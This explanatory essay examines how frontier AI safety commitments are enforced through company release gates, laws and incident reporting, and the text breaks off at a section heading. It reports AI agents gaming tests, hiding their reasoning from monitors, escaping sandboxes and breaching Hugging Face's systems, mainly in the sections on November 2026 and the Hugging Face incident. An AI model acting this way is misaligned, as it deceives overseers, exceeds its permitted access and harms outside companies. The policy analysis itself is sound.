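# Enforcing frontier AI safety commitments: company release gates, civil penalties, false-statement liability and powers to block models

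## The commitments and the three ways to enforce them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write, program and reason across many fields. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. US state laws count a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. Developers and governments worry about a few severe risks, chiefly that a frontier model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into critical computer systems, or escape its developer's control. Since 2023 the leading developers have promised to test for such risks and, in some cases, to hold back a model they cannot make safe. These promises were voluntary at first, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since written parts of them into law, so someone now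 has to decide what happens to a company that breaks them.

Companies make most of their detailed promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they test models for severe risks and what they do with the results. The main part of a framework is the if-then commitment, a promise to put a certain safeguard in place before release if a test shows that a model has a certain dangerous ability. The level of ability that triggers the safeguard is called a capability threshold, and the company sets it in advance.

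The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, contains a release gate, an internal rule against deploying a model until stated conditions are met. If a model could significantly help people with only basic technical training (such as an undergraduate science degree) to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards before releasing it. These included defences against misuse and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

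An outsider who wants to enforce a commitment like this needs to know which test determines if the condition has been met, and whether the safeguard was working on the day of release. Many of the promises companies have made to governments are too vague for either question to apply.

### The voluntary promises, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies agreed to red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous behaviour), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study the risks to society, and use AI to address large social problems. They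 intended to keep these commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

The White House commitments were narrower than the publicity suggested. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September text instead compared new models with the signing company's own best model. Neither text set a threshold at which a company would have to withhold a model, and the White House created no way to check compliance.

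The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, came much closer to an enforceable form. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without mitigation. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The commitments turned if-then policies that only a few developers had held into an industry promise. But each company still chose its own thresholds and tests, and there was no penalty beyond embarrassment for missing the deadline or ignoring the framework.

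President Trump and six technology executives signed the latest commitment, a short accord, at the White House on September 29, 2026. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI. Reports differ on its name. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

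The text runs to two pages, one of them for signatures, and Mascellino gives the fullest account of its contents. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
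- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the fixes happen.

The clause about hacking was a response to recent cases, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models under test reached outside their test environments. The Hugging Face incident was one of these cases.

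Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", which in context meant that the companies had given their word and would police themselves. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, and Duball notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), and he promised to name an official to oversee the agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he was only considering such a board and had not specified any members. Asked about misuse, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch wrongdoers. Duball points out that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which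 pursues companies for deceptive claims.

The signatories acknowledged that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. Outside experts were divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was meant to balance room for innovation with regulation, and told Rugaber and colleagues that innovation includes work on making models safer. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the hacking disclosures. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

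The accord is more specific than the earlier promises about who does the checking, but less specific about what happens after a bad result. It adds an outside auditor and a board committee to the 2023 list, although some of the signatories already had one or the other. In Mascellino's account, no layer names a capability threshold or makes release depend on passing a test, and the reports go to the company's own board. The Seoul commitments went further on the central matter of holding back a dangerous model.

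### How companies kept the 2023 commitments

Of the six companies that signed in September 2026, all but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments, so there is a record to judge them by, at least up to 2025. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and applied them to all 16 signatories, making 480 judgements. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and no point if the researchers didn't find sufficient evidence. They searched by hand and with a scripted AI search tool, with a cutoff of December 31, 2024. Two of them independently scored every item, agreed 75.6% of the time, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

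The average company earned just over half the points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The five companies that later signed the 2026 accord scored between 50% (Nvidia) and 83% (OpenAI).

Companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. That figure flatters them, because a company that makes no audio or image models got full marks by default; among those that do make them, the average was 84%. They did worst on protecting model weights, at 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero there, Meta and Nvidia among them, and no company met all three indicators. (The later conference version by Wang and colleagues also prints 22.9% for this item, but with eleven companies on zero and the rest on two indicators at most, the average cannot exceed 21%.)

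Some individual indicators matter more for enforcement than the averages. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, awarded for building safety assessments into the pre-launch process and giving the team real tools to block malicious users. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which customers want to read about anyway. This evidence suggests that companies complied most readily where the promise matched what the market or an industry standard already rewarded.

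The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Companies had not promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting, and they may have good reasons for not disclosing how they protect their model weights. Some scores are therefore probably too low. Others may be too high. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also cannot show whether the 2023 commitments changed any company's conduct, because it doesn't measure what the companies would have done without them.

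I would not read too much into the ranking of individual companies, then.

The two scorers often disagreed, which is the finding most relevant to enforcement. Wang and colleagues name the commitments' ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement. If two careful readers with the same documents cannot agree whether a company kept its promise, a regulator will struggle to prove that it did not. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show completion, fit the kind of company that signs them, and allow public verification, for instance through a transparency report six months after signing.

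### The laws that turned promises into duties

Legislators have mostly adopted the last of those recommendations. Their laws let each company decide much of what its safety framework contains, but they require the company to publish the framework, and they attach legal consequences to it.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and places its main duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also send the state summaries of its risk assessments for internal deployment, meaning the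 use of a model inside the company. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. The Act sets no capability thresholds of its own, but a large developer that departs from its published framework breaks the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, applies from January 1, 2027. Amendments agreed with the legislature brought it close to California's law, with the same focus on large frontier developers and published safety frameworks. Developers must report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

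Illinois followed with its own law in 2026. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three states' laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* and finds that all of them require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting from developers of the most powerful models. Bailey defends this design by arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The drawback is that a company with a weak framework is held to a lower standard than one with a demanding framework.

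The EU's AI Act reaches further, covering providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it has no revenue test. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, with the European Commission's powers to enforce them starting a year later. Providers of models already on the market before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories commit to a safety framework and to going ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Companies that don't sign must show compliance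 some other way.

### Three enforcement models

These promises and laws rely on three different ways of making a company keep a safety commitment.

| Enforcement model | Who decides | What triggers action | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company release gate | The company's executives or board | A test result that reaches a capability threshold while the required safeguard is missing | No release, or a delayed or limited one |
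| Government penalty | A regulator or court, often after an attorney general sues | Breach of a legal duty, including the duty not to make false safety statements | A civil penalty, sometimes with an injunction |
| Blocking power | A government authority | An official finding that a model is too dangerous or breaks the law | An order to restrict, stop or withdraw the model |

The release gate is the only one of the three that a company can operate alone, and it can take effect before any harm occurs. According to Rugaber and colleagues, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House signing. The gate's weakness is that the people who decide lose money by waiting. People outside the company decide on a penalty, but it usually comes after the breach. A blocking power lets the government stop a model before or after release, and depending on the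 statute, the government may not need to show that the company broke any promise.

Private lawsuits also put pressure on companies from outside this scheme. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under California's computer access and fraud law. But such suits seek redress for an injury, and a company can break a safety commitment without having injured anyone yet.

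False-statement liability belongs in the table's second row because it is a kind of government penalty, but a false or misleading statement triggers it. Suppose a company's framework requires a test for biological risk and the company skips it. Under a law like California's, skipping the test is a breach. If the company then announces that the model passed, the announcement is a separate breach, which the state can pursue by comparing the claim with the company's internal records. A company may also follow its framework fully and still mislead the public about how dangerous its model is. False claims about voluntary promises can lead to liability too. No law requires signatories of the September 2026 accord to hire an outside auditor, but a company that falsely claimed to have hired one could face a case for deception.

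## Running a release gate inside the company

At a release gate, staff test the model, compare the results with the capability thresholds and report on whether the safeguards work. An internal body reviews their findings, an executive decides whether to release the model, and the board of directors may be able to reverse the decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks that follow roughly this order. They differ in who can stop a release and in how easily the company can exempt itself from its own rules.

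### From the test to the decision

Capability tests can wrongly favour release. If testers prompt a model badly or give it too few attempts, it scores below its real ability and looks safer than it is. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it found tests that lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, and a round of testing that finished three days late. It listed these lapses in its public log of changes to the policy and judged that they posed minimal risk (Anthropic, 2026).

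Since October 2024, Anthropic has required its staff to make a positive case that a model is well short of a threshold, instead of fixing its tests in advance. It does this because the most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This approach suits a fast-moving technology, but an outsider cannot point to a particular score that should have stopped a release.

Comparing the evidence with a threshold also takes considerable judgement, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus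 4.6 fell short of an earlier version of this threshold, but added that ruling out that a model had reached it was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

On November 9, in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it reported that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the first finding concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. But an enforcer would have to know which finding triggers the company's duties.

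The next step is to report on the safeguards. Anthropic now does this in a Risk Report, which covers what the models can do, how well the protections work, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months rather than with each new model. It must also produce a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

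At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and collect criticism from other staff and usually from trusted outsiders. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. The policy doesn't say what happens if the CEO and the officer disagree. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if a major role in the decision is played by marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

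OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the board a stronger position on paper. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, then decides and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board has written authority to reverse the decision on an individual release, as well as the power any board has to pressure or replace a chief executive.

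Google DeepMind's arrangement is less clear. The February 2025 version of its framework allowed general release of a model with a critical capability only after a suitable corporate body had found the safety case (the written argument that the risk is acceptable) adequate. It gave several internal councils as examples of such a body. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a new governance section, which a newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls thin. The analysis welcomes the tighter security that the April 2026 version requires against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

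After a refusal at the gate, the company can add safeguards and test again, limit access to chosen customers, or keep the model for its own staff. It rarely abandons the model. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for models at its High level of danger. Models at its Critical level also need them during development, so a refusal at that level can halt training.

### The clauses that let a company out

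Every framework leaves some decisions to the company's discretion. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, makes the judgement calls on what the policy means. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company has to be, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This discretion matters under a law like California's, which punishes a company for departing from its own framework, because a company that uses discretion the framework grants has arguably not departed from it.

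OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, find that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders can readily check only the announcement. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

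A company's right to amend its own policy may be the biggest loophole in its release gate. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. Between February and July 2026 it issued five versions, two of which redefined the threshold for automated AI research. The July change narrowed the threshold, so that a dramatic contribution from AI doesn't count if overall progress is steady or slowing. There is no sign that Anthropic did this to avoid a duty, since it announced four months later that it had met the threshold. It also keeps a public change log, so critics can see what it has altered.

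It can also be unclear which document is legally binding. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses statutory requirements in separate compliance documents. In May 2026, OpenAI similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet California and EU law. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation and said it includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. A regulator would first have to show that a broken promise was part of the framework the law makes enforceable.

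The early gates left a gap because they restricted a model's release but not its use by the company's own staff. Both companies now cover internal deployment in part. Anthropic's Risk Reports include internal models whose risks significantly exceed those already reported, and at a minimum any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review that precedes internal deployment. The public analysis can come later, because Anthropic has 30 days to publish it after deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, and the model may be in use during that time.

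### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained an unconditional promise not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that promise in the rewritten policy of February 24, 2026. According to Firstpost, Anthropic confirmed that it would no longer keep its commitment to pause or delay when a model outpaced the company's safety measures, and blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

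Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If one company pauses while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this has not yet happened, but it gave up the promise because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

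The current policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends, for example, security strong enough to resist most state-backed thieves, which the think tank RAND calls Security Level 4. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that this used to be among the mitigations Anthropic had to have in place before going further. GovAI also stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

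The only remaining parts of the pause are commitments that depend on competitors. Most concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
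| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| At least one competitor is close behind or ahead and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

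The last row is an inference from the other three. It describes the case in which a promise to pause would harm Anthropic the most, which is probably also the most likely case, given how many companies are near the frontier. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it would have that freedom without any policy.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and he quotes some who now consider all such promises worthless. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic could have made its policy conditional on other companies from the start, and calls the switch from an unconditional policy "massive". The critics are right that the central promise is gone. GovAI is also right about existing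 protections, but its observation concerns the models of early 2026, and the promise was about the dangerous models still to come.

Under the 2025 policy, a finding similar to the November 10 one on automated research would have obliged Anthropic to have stronger safeguards in place or stop. Under the 2026 policy, the finding leads to a programme of work that doesn't by itself delay a release, including ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and Risk Reports with external review.

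Anthropic chose to slow down that month. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, disclosed a delay to its next model in an essay published on November 30. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the company had put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also describes a training delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would be a much bigger step.

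### How OpenAI changed its rules after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few weeks later, on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days.

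OpenAI's August 18 response, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, describes more secure research environments, wider monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work, and more alignment research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for deployment, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. Much other work on Astra and on hacking was to stay paused until it met a tougher security standard. The new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

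On September 1 OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model meets the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was still applying the framework of April 2025, although it had announced the rewrite two weeks earlier. OpenAI treated a misaligned model acting on its own as a danger during internal development as well as after release. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out separate safeguards for each stage: isolated environments for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse for public release.

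In effect, OpenAI has moved its gate from the day of release to the earlier stages of training and internal use. The July break-in explains why. It involved models that no customer could yet use, so a gate that applied only to release would not have prevented it.

The rewrite came amid a dispute about the staff who run the gate. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded in July its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The dispute matters because the Safety Advisory Group and the CEO can't be better informed than the people who test the models for them.

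### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) measures how much these frameworks commit companies to do. The researchers, from the safety organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each score with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

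Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
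| Treating risks (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance, which covers who can stop a release, has the widest gap. The median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and only three others mentioned anything similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Companies can fix most of this by copying each other, without any scientific advance.

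The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since frontier AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that aviation built up over decades. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, also led the work that supplied its benchmark. Like the scores for the 2023 commitments, these scores measure documents rather than conduct. For most purposes, comparing the median with the best practice is more useful than looking at the absolute scores, because it measures companies against what a competitor has already accepted.

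The results are also out of date for companies that have since rewritten their frameworks. Anthropic's 34%, for example, applies to its earlier policy, which still contained the promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some commitments weakened over time without clear justification, and warned that companies that measure their risk against competitors could lower their standards together.

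### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged that the model was so much better at hacking than earlier models that general release would be unsafe. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organisations, which used the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the new model's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

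This is roughly how a gate should work. Anthropic knew about the danger before anyone outside could have, kept the model from the public until it had built safeguards, and gave defenders a head start. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), an independent check by the research group Epoch AI, supports part of Anthropic's reasoning. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

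However, Anthropic's written policy did not require the restriction. Its capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not hacking. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, it would have been hard to accuse the company of crossing one of its own thresholds. OpenAI does have a threshold for hacking, and Astra's test results triggered duties under it. The Mythos Preview case is good evidence of how Anthropic's managers used their judgement in April 2026, but it gives a regulator no rule to enforce if they judge differently next time.

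### The models held back in November 2026

Seven months later, many of the people who build these models doubted that the next ones could be released. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

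Her sources gave two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety rules. Companies also monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but the most advanced models have shown a pattern of hiding that reasoning or writing a cover story for the monitors. The second problem directly affects the release gate, because a good test result is no longer strong evidence of safety if the model can mislead its testers.

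Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several feared that executives would put profit first or had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost to itself.

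The sources are anonymous, and people worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical of their colleagues. Even on their account, the release gates were working, since the models they feared had not been released. Their complaint was about internal use. A company that keeps its most dangerous model for its own research still runs the risk that the model will escape control or sabotage the work, and it gains a competitive advantage from the model in the meantime. A release gate with no matching rule for internal deployment could even encourage companies to keep such models for themselves.

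### Commercial pressure and rivals

The main advantage of a company gate is speed. OpenAI publicly warned about Astra within days of getting new test results. A regulator would have needed access to an unreleased model and staff able to test it, and few regulators have either.

The evidence on how far the cost of waiting distorts companies' decisions is mixed. OpenAI accepted a substantial computing bill for monitoring and stopped valuable training runs, though only after its models had broken into another company. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its delay in November. Investors may reward caution, at least when the delay is short and the company is in a strong position. But one day's share price is weak evidence of what would happen if a company held back its main product for a year while its rivals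 kept selling theirs.

Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also work in favour of safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits who choose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. Amodei adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He still regards a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The decision to stop would depend on the company's own beliefs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

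Recruitment probably spreads inexpensive practices. It is less likely to spread a long and expensive delay, because a company that delays loses customers to those that don't. For such a delay to spread, competitors would have to delay together. In the United States, each company may slow down on its own, but an agreement to do so could be illegal, because antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply.

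In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and leaders of other companies also publicly supported slowing down. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that these public statements amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

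Both positions are reasonable for different kinds of work. A company can test its own models and hold them back without consulting anyone, as Altman's remark implies. But Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on strong evidence about how capable and how safe its rivals' models are. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its rivals could supply that information, but their lawyers may advise against it because of the subscribers' complaint.

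Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss. Such guidance could make it safer to exchange test results and safety methods. It would be unlikely to cover an agreement to delay products, which would relieve a company of having to hold back alone. Amodei's November essay instead proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside audits and limit the pace of development. If a statute set the same limits for every developer, they would not need to agree on limits among themselves.

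## Finding out whether a commitment was broken

Most of the evidence that a developer has broken a safety commitment is inside the company. Outsiders can't tell a test that the staff skipped from one the model passed, and only the staff can read the logs of an unreleased model. An enforcer can obtain this evidence in four ways: legally required incident reports, outside audits, disclosures by employees, and a regulator's power to demand documents or test the model.

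### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can file reports too. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027. Large developers must also submit summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

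New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents will apply from January 2027, and Illinois also requires incident reports. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for companies that signed it: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

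A short reporting deadline helps only if the event counts as an incident, and the company is the first to decide whether it does. California's definition of an incident was first seriously tested in the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, and each agent should have been cut off from the internet and from the other agents.

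Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. They looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages on an internal software server. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and report that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The main aim of the attack was to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13 and downloaded four private code repositories.

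OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. Around May 26 an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software server. They took the server offline and blocked the routes the agents had used. They let hacking tests resume on July 7, and the agents found another way out the next day.

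Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had breached its systems, without identifying the source. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its test agents, and on July 20 it found that they held credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. OpenAI disclosed this to Hugging Face that day and to the public on July 21.

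OpenAI knew on July 5 that its agents had broken into one of its own systems, and on July 20 that they had probably broken into someone else's. It accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time. If a law counts its reporting deadline from discovery, and a company has not discovered an incident until its senior staff understand it, then poor internal communication postpones the duty to report.

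### Why California did not require a report

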